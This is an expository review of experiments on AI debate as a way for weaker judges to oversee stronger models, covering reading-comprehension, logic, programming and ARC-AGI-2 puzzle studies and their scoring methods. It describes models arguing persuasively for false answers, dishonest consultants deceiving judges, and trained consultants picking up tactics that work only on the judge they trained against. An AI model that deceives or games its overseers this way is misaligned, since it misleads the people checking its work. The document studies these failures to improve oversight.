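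A capability gap is harder to measure. Carro and colleagues used benchmark rank, choosing Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater because it ranked above all their model judges on public leaderboards. They argue that a broad measure suits the purpose because superhuman AI would surpass people in many abilities at once, including persuasion. But rank doesn't show how far apart two models are on a particular task. When the five commercial models used as judges had no instilled belief, they already answered between 85 and 93 per cent of the questions correctly before the debate. Carro and colleagues recorded these answers for every judge, which gave them a second, more specific check.

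The solo solve rate is the share of problems that a model solves without help. Elasky and colleagues measured it for both models in each of their five pairings.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves (%) | Judge solves (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 8.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | 13.2 |
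| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 8.7 |
| Abstract puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| Abstract puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 |

The puzzles come from the 120-problem evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, in which an answer counts only if it matches a hidden grid exactly. At these rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 75 of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solves 15. Even if Pro solves every puzzle that Flash does, it solves 60 more that Flash cannot, so on at least half of the set the judge may have to assess a correct answer that it could not have produced. Pro also fails on 45 puzzles, which gives a critic wrong answers to expose. With 120 puzzles, chance could shift the difference of 50 percentage points by about ten in either direction, so chance does not explain the gap.

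But the judge only has to check a solution, which is often easier than finding one. Elasky and colleagues found that models which solved 60 to 74 per cent of problems correctly assessed 76 to 91 per cent of proposed solutions. So they also compared how well the critic and the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones when the judge saw only the problem and the solution.

Their score for this is macro-F1. It starts with a separate score for each class, right solutions and wrong solutions:

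F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the class of correct solutions, a hit is a correct solution that the judge approves, a false alarm is a wrong one that it approves, and a miss is a correct one that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70 per cent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because its F1 is 140/170, or 0.82, for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones.

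Comparing debaters and judges by solve rate can give a different picture of the gap than comparing how well they assess solutions. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B lead their judges by almost the same amount in solve rate, but debate helped only the Qwen judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at assessing solutions, so it could add little to the judge's own assessment. Qwen3.5-35B had a larger lead in solve rate than either, 13.2 points, but was only 0.7 points better than its judge at assessing solutions, and debate did not help that judge. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. Still, these results are a good reason to measure how well the critic assesses solutions, since the judge is supposed to benefit from that skill.

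### Tasks and models that leave no room for an effect

Debate can do little for a judge that already answers most questions correctly. If the judge is right 85 per cent of the time alone, debate can raise its accuracy by at most 15 percentage points. Khan and colleagues had this problem with the standard question sets they tried first, on which the judge scored above 70 per cent unaided.

As models improve, they solve nearly all of an existing benchmark, which is then called saturated. A strong proposer then makes too few errors for a critic to find, which leaves the judge little room to improve. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either saturated or had unreliable answer keys, which can make a judge lose marks for a correct verdict. They chose the hardest suitable benchmarks they could find. Debate transcripts helped them find mismatches between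 the written instructions and the tests in one of these, a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench.

Choosing harder questions helps only if the debaters can still answer them. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA with GPT-4, which scored below 40 per cent. The debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case, so their arguments did not help the judge.

Researchers can also use weaker debaters. A weaker proposer makes more mistakes for the judge to catch, but a critic of the same strength may be less able to point them out. Elasky and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3.5-35B as the judge in one pairing and the debater in another. It failed on 35 per cent of the programming problems, compared with 26 per cent for Qwen3.5-122B, but as a debater it had almost no advantage over its judge in assessing solutions. A null result from such a pairing is weak evidence about what a strong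 critic could do.

The gap between judge and debater can also be too small for debate to help much. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had produced the debates. When shown only the solution, the larger judge had a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the smaller one. With debate, the two scored almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.83. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3, mainly because the stronger judge needed less help.

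If the gap between the judge and the debaters is too large, the judge may not be able to follow the debate. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than when it answered alone, even when the debaters had a text that it could not see. They considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were weaker than the debaters but not too weak, the most informative judges for studying scalable oversight. Carro and colleagues tentatively interpret their model results as consistent with debate working best at an intermediate gap, but they did not vary the gap directly.

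Researchers can use this idea to explain away almost any failure of debate by saying afterwards that the judge was too weak or too strong. The explanation is more convincing if they first measure the gap between judge and debaters and predict which judges will benefit. Elasky and colleagues recommend such a check before anyone uses debate to produce training rewards.

### Who chooses the answer

Many experiments assign the debaters their answers, so one of them has to defend a false one. Developers train most models to be honest, and such models often concede when assigned a false answer. These concessions make the judge's task too easy to test whether debate exposes a determined liar. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by using the most plausible wrong answer to each question. They also gave both debaters the same instructions, since telling one of them that its answer was false made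 it more likely to concede.

Assigning the consultant an answer also makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposes training the consultant to be as convincing as possible and letting it choose which answer to defend. After training, the user accepts the answer it chooses.

Roger's argument for open consultancy does not rely on the consultant being honest. Suppose the best case for the right answer would convince the judge with probability 0.8, and the best case for the wrong answer with probability 0.6. If the consultant chooses whichever answer is more likely to convince the judge, it will always choose the right one. Under assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts any case that seems more likely than not to be right will accept either case, and so will be right only half the time. The judge's feedback favours the right answer in both arrangements,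 but the consultant can use that feedback to choose an answer only in open consultancy.

Roger adds that letting a model choose its side can help with long calculations. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then argue for the result, whereas a debater with an assigned answer has little reason to work through a calculation that may support its opponent. He concludes that researchers should check that debate beats open consultancy, which is simpler to run.

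Akbir Khan, the lead author of the 2024 paper on persuasive debaters, objected in the comments that the right answer won't necessarily be more convincing in consultancy. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might believe it. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose. If the probabilities in the example are reversed, a dishonest open consultant will choose the wrong answer every time, while assigned consultancy will still be right half the time.

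The dispute is about whether open consultancy would be safe to use, which depends on how well the judge can recognise the truth from one side's case. Open consultancy is worth including as a baseline either way.

Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy without training, in which the consultant defended the answer it would give if asked directly. The consultant chose correctly on 88 per cent of questions with a hidden text, 84 per cent of text questions without one, and 71 per cent of questions with images. They compared this with open debate, in which one debater defended its preferred answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges noticed wrong choices better in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more correct ones.

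Elasky and colleagues go further and let the critic agree with the proposer, so neither model has to defend an answer it would mark as wrong. The judge can also use the critic's agreement as evidence.

### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. Their counterexample, OpenTrust, is open consultancy with a judge who always believes the AI. In a small test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so OpenTrust would score very highly on judge accuracy despite involving no supervision.

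Their benchmark instead measures the agent score difference, which is how much more an AI earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the AI argue for that. In the consultancy example, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, because the AI convinces the judge as often by lying as by telling the truth.

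When both debaters are copies of one model and speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is honest. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false answer 0.2, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 1.39. This score also allows a fair comparison with a judge who has no help. A judge without access to a hidden text might give each answer 0.5, which scores zero and offers no reward for truth.

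Sudhir and colleagues also model how an AI that seeks a high score would choose its side. The probability that it argues for the truth is

e^(*D*/*β*) ÷ (1 + e^(*D*/*β*))

where *D* is the agent score difference and *β* sets how random the choice is. With *D* = 0.29, the AI chooses the truth 57 per cent of the time if *β* is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if *β* is 0.1. When *β* is very large, the choice is a coin toss, as in assigned consultancy. When *β* is close to zero, the AI always takes the side that pays better, which is how Roger expects a fully trained open consultant to behave.

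Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated their method on 100 word problems, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. Debate rewarded the truth most. Assigned consultancy did worse than the judge alone, and they suspect that conversation with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The method relies on models arguing well for false answers when told to. If a model argues for them less well than it could, the score will overstate how much a protocol rewards the truth.

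## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

In their 2018 experiment on handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information the judge could not see. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Researchers made the same substitution in experiments up to 2024, first with images and then with short stories.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

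The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, and one named the correct digit while the other named a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. A debater could not misreport a pixel but could pick a misleading one.

The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It chose whichever of the two digits the debaters had named it rated more likely. The debaters needed no training because a search program chose each pixel by trying out 10,000 continuations of the game against the judge.

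| Percentage of images decided correctly | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Debate, liar free to change its claim | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| Debate, liar committed to one digit | 85.2 | 88.9 |

In the last row, an image counted as correct only if the honest debater won separate games against all nine false digits. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance, because an uncommitted liar could steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit best fitted the pixels already shown.

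The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that these lies worked because debaters could reveal only the bright pixels that make up the digit. If the rules had allowed dark pixels, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing one where an 8 would have a stroke.

The baseline was weak because random pixels give the judge less information than well-chosen ones. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having an informed player choose the pixels, whether or not that player had an opponent. The experiment had no condition in which one player chose all the pixels.

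Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, and each debater could reveal only one pixel. In their example, Alice truthfully says that a green spot is the cat's eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below the spot, so Bob has to invent something else. If Bob does not reveal a pixel to dispute a claim about its colour, he in effect admits that the claim is true, so the judge can learn from pixels that nobody reveals. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game, but they played it only informally.

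### Short debates that did not help

Researchers next turned to QuALITY, whose stories run to about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and, for each question, produce one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story.

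The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the full story during that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts, and some also saw both the extracts and the arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong answer was one that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best decoy. Workers answered 68.0 per cent of these correctly with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the extracts added, and 71.7 per cent with the extracts and arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

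So the extracts helped, but the arguments added nothing. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the format might be the cause, because the two arguments were independent and neither included criticism of the other.

Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paying ten writers to attack the existing arguments. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer took the ship's worry about damaged passengers as a hint, since bounty hunters would want their captives intact. The writer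 attacking this argument pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship saying that its masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers.

Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, again had access to the story. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain.

| Percentage of judgements | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
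| Extracts only | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Extracts, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |

The differences are not statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, the share of wrong answers fell to between 13 and 14 per cent with or without arguments. Poor writing is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear difference, since the arguments in a sample that they graded averaged more than 7 out of 10.

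In both studies, the judges could consult the story, and the comparison group already had extracts chosen by people who had read it. Arguments could help only if judges learned something from them that they would not have learned from good evidence and a few minutes of searching.

### Longer debates and no access to the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, so the judge saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted from it. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, of which at most 250 could be quotation. The debaters were people, most of them with experience of competitive debating. The judge could question them after each round and decided when to end the debate.

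A scoring rule rewarded judges for being right, for being honest about their confidence, and for stopping early:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who continued three times and finished 80 per cent sure of the right answer would score −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47, while one who gave each answer a 50 per cent chance at the outset would score −1.

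| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy (%) | 84 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge did better than they would have by always giving each answer a 50 per cent probability. This was also the first positive result for debate on a realistic task, although the statistical support is weak. The difference between 84 and 74 per cent has a *p*-value of 0.04, and samples of this size are compatible with a true gain between almost nothing and about 20 points. Michael and colleagues also began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy baseline until June, by which time the group of participants had changed, and they could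 only partly correct for this.

With GPT-4 as the debater, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, which made up 35 per cent of the quoted material in its debates, compared with 3 per cent in human debates. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge in 40 per cent of cases. An opponent has little to add when the judge can already tell that the consultant is defending the wrong answer.

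Michael and colleagues offered three reasons why their human debates had helped when the earlier ones had not. Their debaters always had to expect another reply, which made false claims riskier. Their judges could ask questions. The judges also could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debate.

Later experiments weakened the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that a model judge was as accurate after one round, with no replies, as after two. Neither experiment used human debaters, so they are not conclusive, but hiding the story now looks like the most important of the three changes.

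The baseline had also changed, so both results can be correct. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add to evidence by comparing extracts with and without arguments. Michael and colleagues compared two opposing debaters with a single consultant, which measured what an opponent adds to a one-sided case. They did not include a condition in which the judge received well-chosen quotations without arguments, the condition that had done best in 2022.

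### Persuasive models with verified quotations

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden stories but replaced the human debaters with language models. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, and their wider comparisons included GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Debates lasted three rounds, and the debaters wrote simultaneously and could reason privately first. The quotation checker ignored capitalization and punctuation but otherwise required an exact match, so it could catch invented quotations but not genuine ones taken out of context.

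To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which means generating N arguments and keeping the one that a scoring model prefers. In the main experiment N was 16, and each speech went through these steps:

1. The debater wrote 16 versions of its speech, and the program checked the quotations in each.
2. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo that had not seen the story read each version beside a stock reply from the opponent, which simply asserted that the other answer was better.
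3. That copy gave the probability that it would choose the debater's answer.
4. The version with the highest probability went into the debate.

The selection did not depend on the correct answer, so a version that misled the scoring model would beat a less convincing one that informed it.

| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
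| Consultancy, answer assigned | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Full story | 92.5 | at least 89 (estimate) |

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method closes. With no help as the baseline and the full story as the ceiling, debate closed about three-fifths of the gap for the model judge, and consultancy closed about an eighth. The human figures are harder to compare because the judges answered without help on a separate set of 24 questions, and the estimate for the full story comes from the people who originally tested QuALITY.

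Debate also gave human judges a better sense of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 per cent of those. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95 and 98 per cent.

Model debaters succeeded here after failing in 2023. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the team "got the models to be good enough at debating" for results to appear. The selection of persuasive arguments cannot be the whole explanation, because debate already beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first pilot with human judges, which used no selection and a version of GPT-4 with the same 32,000-token limit as the one Michael and colleagues had used. Differences in prompting and in the judges may account for some of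 the change. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small course project, also reported a benefit from debate with models that had not been optimised for persuasion.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues wanted a measure of debating skill that did not need an answer key. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

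win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Here *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two ratings. Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters by combining four language models with different amounts of best-of-N sampling and of a technique in which a model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. The debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither debater gained from being given the easier side. The rating of Claude 2.1 without either technique was set at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling averaged 141 across the judges, which corresponds to winning about 69 per cent of debates against that version of Claude 2.1.

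They then used the answer key to give each debater two further ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. The gap between these two ratings matters most. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the copies are equally skilled, so the right answer wins more than half the time only if it is easier to defend. If the debater's rating were 200 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the right answer would win 76 per cent of these debates, about the accuracy that the model judge achieved in the main experiment.

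Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended right answers than when they defended wrong ones. When Khan and colleagues set each debater against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. The trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although they were less accurate. This is the result that most directly supports the hope of Irving and colleagues that training AI systems to win debates would make them truthful.

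In consultancy, by contrast, consultants who became more persuasive improved mainly at defending wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, already trained on human feedback, argued well for right answers from the start and so had more room to improve on wrong ones.

There are several reasons for caution about these trends.

- The choice of language model predicted a debater's rating better than anything else did. The upward trend therefore depends partly on comparing weak models with strong ones, and Arnesen and colleagues call its direction ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4.
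- The fall in consultancy depends on a credulous judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael said that the model judge had believed consultants about 90 per cent of the time. Such a judge cannot score much above 50 per cent.
- Elo ratings from model judges did not carry over neatly to people. Human judges were less accurate with debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 than with debates by GPT-4-Turbo, as the trend predicts. But the first two gave almost the same results, although their ratings were 139 points apart.

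Best-of-N sampling also applies mild optimization pressure, because it picks the best of the arguments a model already produces, whereas training can lead a model to arguments it would almost never have produced before. For GPT-4-Turbo, the benefit of best-of-N levelled off beyond 16 samples.

### Training models to win

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had already used reinforcement learning to train copies of Claude 2 to debate. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because models failed to engage with their opponents, so he reduced the debate to two opening statements, with each debater writing its own without seeing the other's. Each debater's reward depended on how much more strongly the judge favoured its answer than the alternative. The debaters learned to win more often, and best-of-N sampling added further gains.

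In another version, Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time by showing it the correct answers to the training questions. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A second judge, given the same training but no arguments, stayed at about 67 per cent, so the first judge had become better at using the debates and had not just learned to guess.

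That improvement comes from the judge, since each accuracy figure pools the results from all the debaters, weak and strong, and only the judge differs between figures. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect of debater skill on judge accuracy, and thought this probably reflected the limits of the models of the time. A judge that scores 67 per cent without any arguments also has less room to improve through debate than one that scores 48 per cent.

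Arnesen and colleagues returned to the question with two rounds of debate, a better judge and stronger baselines. Before training, GPT-4-Turbo as the judge agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, although only half the consultants were right, and the probabilities it stated were overconfident. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues. This made the judge more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Calibration mattered because the judge's confidence would be the debaters' reward.

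The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, adapted to read a whole story. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned them on existing debates. At each turn, the model in training then wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each to the end. Each speech's score was the judge's average final confidence in its side. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring speech, using a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

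Ordinary DPO records only which response won. The variant also uses the size of the difference, through a target probability of preferring the first speech:

target = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*γ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards of the two speeches, and *γ*, which was 7 for debate, sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the target. If the speeches earned 0.8 and 0.6, the target is about 80 per cent. If the rewards are equal, the target is 50 per cent, and the model learns to favour neither speech.

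After training, the debater won 67 per cent of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31 per cent. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points. Nobody had trained the judge on these debaters' transcripts, and the debaters' reward did not depend on the correct answers, so the gain had to come from changes in how the debaters argued. Training consultants the same way made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

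Training affected the debaters and the consultants differently. The fully trained debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than it had before this stage of training. The consultant quoted 70 per cent fewer, though this figure is noisy, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that some of what the consultants had learned worked only on the judge they had trained against.

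The four-point gain is small, and the experiment is an odd model of oversight because the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debaters. Its only disadvantage was that it could not see the story.

### Whether debate only retrieved hidden quotations

A sceptic could explain all of the reading-comprehension results by saying that the debaters help the judge only by finding relevant parts of the story, not by arguing about them. The judge cannot see the story, so it answers from the parts the debaters supply.

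Much of the evidence fits this account. In 2022 the extracts helped but the arguments did not. Khan and colleagues' model judge did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, and it did worst with arguments alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67 per cent of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

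In Michael and colleagues' data, human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters did, 5.8 per cent against 3.5 per cent, or roughly 1,600 characters against 970 for a story of average length. If judges were simply reading the story through the quotations, they should have done better with consultants, but they did ten points worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes the passage that would prove it. In the same way, Bob's failure to reveal a pixel in the cat photograph told the judge what colour it was.

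The reply answers the simplest version of the sceptic's account, in which only the quantity of text matters, but it is weaker against a version in which the judge needs the right quotations. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the decisive passage. Judges' failure to extract key evidence from such a consultant contributed to 52 per cent of the errors in human consultancies in the study by Michael and colleagues, and to 74 per cent of the errors in consultancies in the study by Khan and colleagues. In a debate, an opponent has every reason to quote that passage. On this version of the account, debate is still mainly a way to find quotations, but it is a good way because it does not rely on the searcher being honest.

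Arnesen and colleagues came closest to separating the possible benefits of debate. They added two baselines in which the judge heard a consultant for each answer but the consultants never saw each other's speeches.

| Protocol | What the judge receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68 |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72 |
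| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75 |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77 |

Most of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy came from the judge hearing and comparing both sides. The debaters' replies to each other can account for at most two of those points, and perhaps fewer, because the consultants had also trained without an opponent and quoted less. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. This fits poorly with the original theory, which relies mainly on debaters' ability to expose lies.

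Their debaters may have been bad at refutation. Michael and colleagues asked judges to rate from 1 to 5 how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments, and human debaters averaged 2.5 while GPT-4 averaged 1.6. An 8-billion-parameter model may well do no better than GPT-4. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tried double consultancy, so replies may have contributed more when skilled people debated.

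For models, though, the evidence suggests that these debates worked because the two opposing advocates each quoted passages that the other would have left out. That would be useful wherever a supervisor has too much material to read and can trust the extracts. It gives little reason to expect the same benefit when the judge already has all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning. Michael noted in his 2024 talk that Google DeepMind's tests of that kind had not favoured debate.

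## Experiments in which the judge sees everything but reasons less well

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first broad test of debate without hidden evidence. They also included some questions with a text hidden from the judge, so they could compare both kinds of asymmetry using the same models and protocols.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see: the QuALITY stories, the Wikipedia passages for BoolQ, and an expert's explanation in one version of GPQA. In five others, nothing was hidden from the judge: MMLU, GPQA without the explanation, primary-school arithmetic, TruthfulQA (questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods) and PrOntoQA (logic exercises, such as working out from a list of rules whether a cat called Fae is herbivorous). The ninth, MMMU, had college-level questions about images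 that the judge could also see.

Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each task, each with two possible answers. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, writing four drafts of every speech and using the most persuasive one. In consultancy, the same model argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on every type of task. For the image questions, however, Kenton and colleagues call the difference significant in their main text but not in an appendix. The comparison with direct question answering is more informative, because assigned consultancy is easy to beat.

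| Judge | Debate against no help, text hidden | Debate against no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

When the text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest of the four, but all four did better still when they read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, the two most informative judges were GPT-3.5, which gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had no clear gain. Kenton and colleagues tested several judges on several types of task, so a single *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct question answering did not differ significantly.

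Changing the debate format made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or in turn did not matter. Choosing the best of four drafts did not noticeably help the judge either. Kenton and colleagues consider these results mildly discouraging. Extra rounds should help if debaters use them to expose each other's errors, and choosing the best draft approximates training with less compute.

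Kenton and colleagues also repeated the test of whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate, using five debaters ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. All five defended right answers more successfully than wrong ones. When a text was hidden from the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had found. When nothing was hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge depends less on the debaters when it can work on the question independently. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* found no such relationship when judges had a disadvantage in reasoning but not in information. Those judges also tended to favour debaters related to them. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B.

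To find out why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were logic exercises, and in 11 of them the judge itself made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this information. The 12 debates from TruthfulQA failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

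In the logic exercises, the debaters often did what the theory requires, but the judge judged poorly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training gives models plenty of practice at answering questions but little at judging debates. They suggest training judges for the task before concluding that debate cannot beat direct question answering.

### A critic that may agree

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested much stronger models in a different format. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic from the same model says whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches at the same time, and the judge rules on the solution. The baseline was open consultancy. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, which automated tests can grade, and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

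Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which does not reward a judge for approving nearly everything. The table shows the change in macro-F1, in points of 0.01, and the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (95% interval) | Wrong solutions accepted: consultancy → debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0 → 8.7 |
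| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3 → 8.3 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7 → 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3 → 14.9 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges. For the other two, Elasky and colleagues can rule out gains of more than about three to five points, but not smaller ones.

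Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, accepted 22 wrong solutions after consultancy and 10 after debate, and rejected hardly any correct ones in either condition. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances more harmful than false rejections, because in training a false acceptance would reward a model for flawed work, whereas a false rejection would only withhold a reward for correct work.

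On the puzzles, a one-sided explanation made the judge more likely to accept a solution, whether it was right or wrong. When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed solution, 21.0 per cent of its verdicts rejected a correct solution and 16.0 per cent accepted a wrong one. When the proposer also defended the solution, false rejections fell to 2.5 per cent of verdicts, but false acceptances rose to 27.7 per cent. When a critic was added, false rejections stayed low and false acceptances fell to 18.5 per cent.

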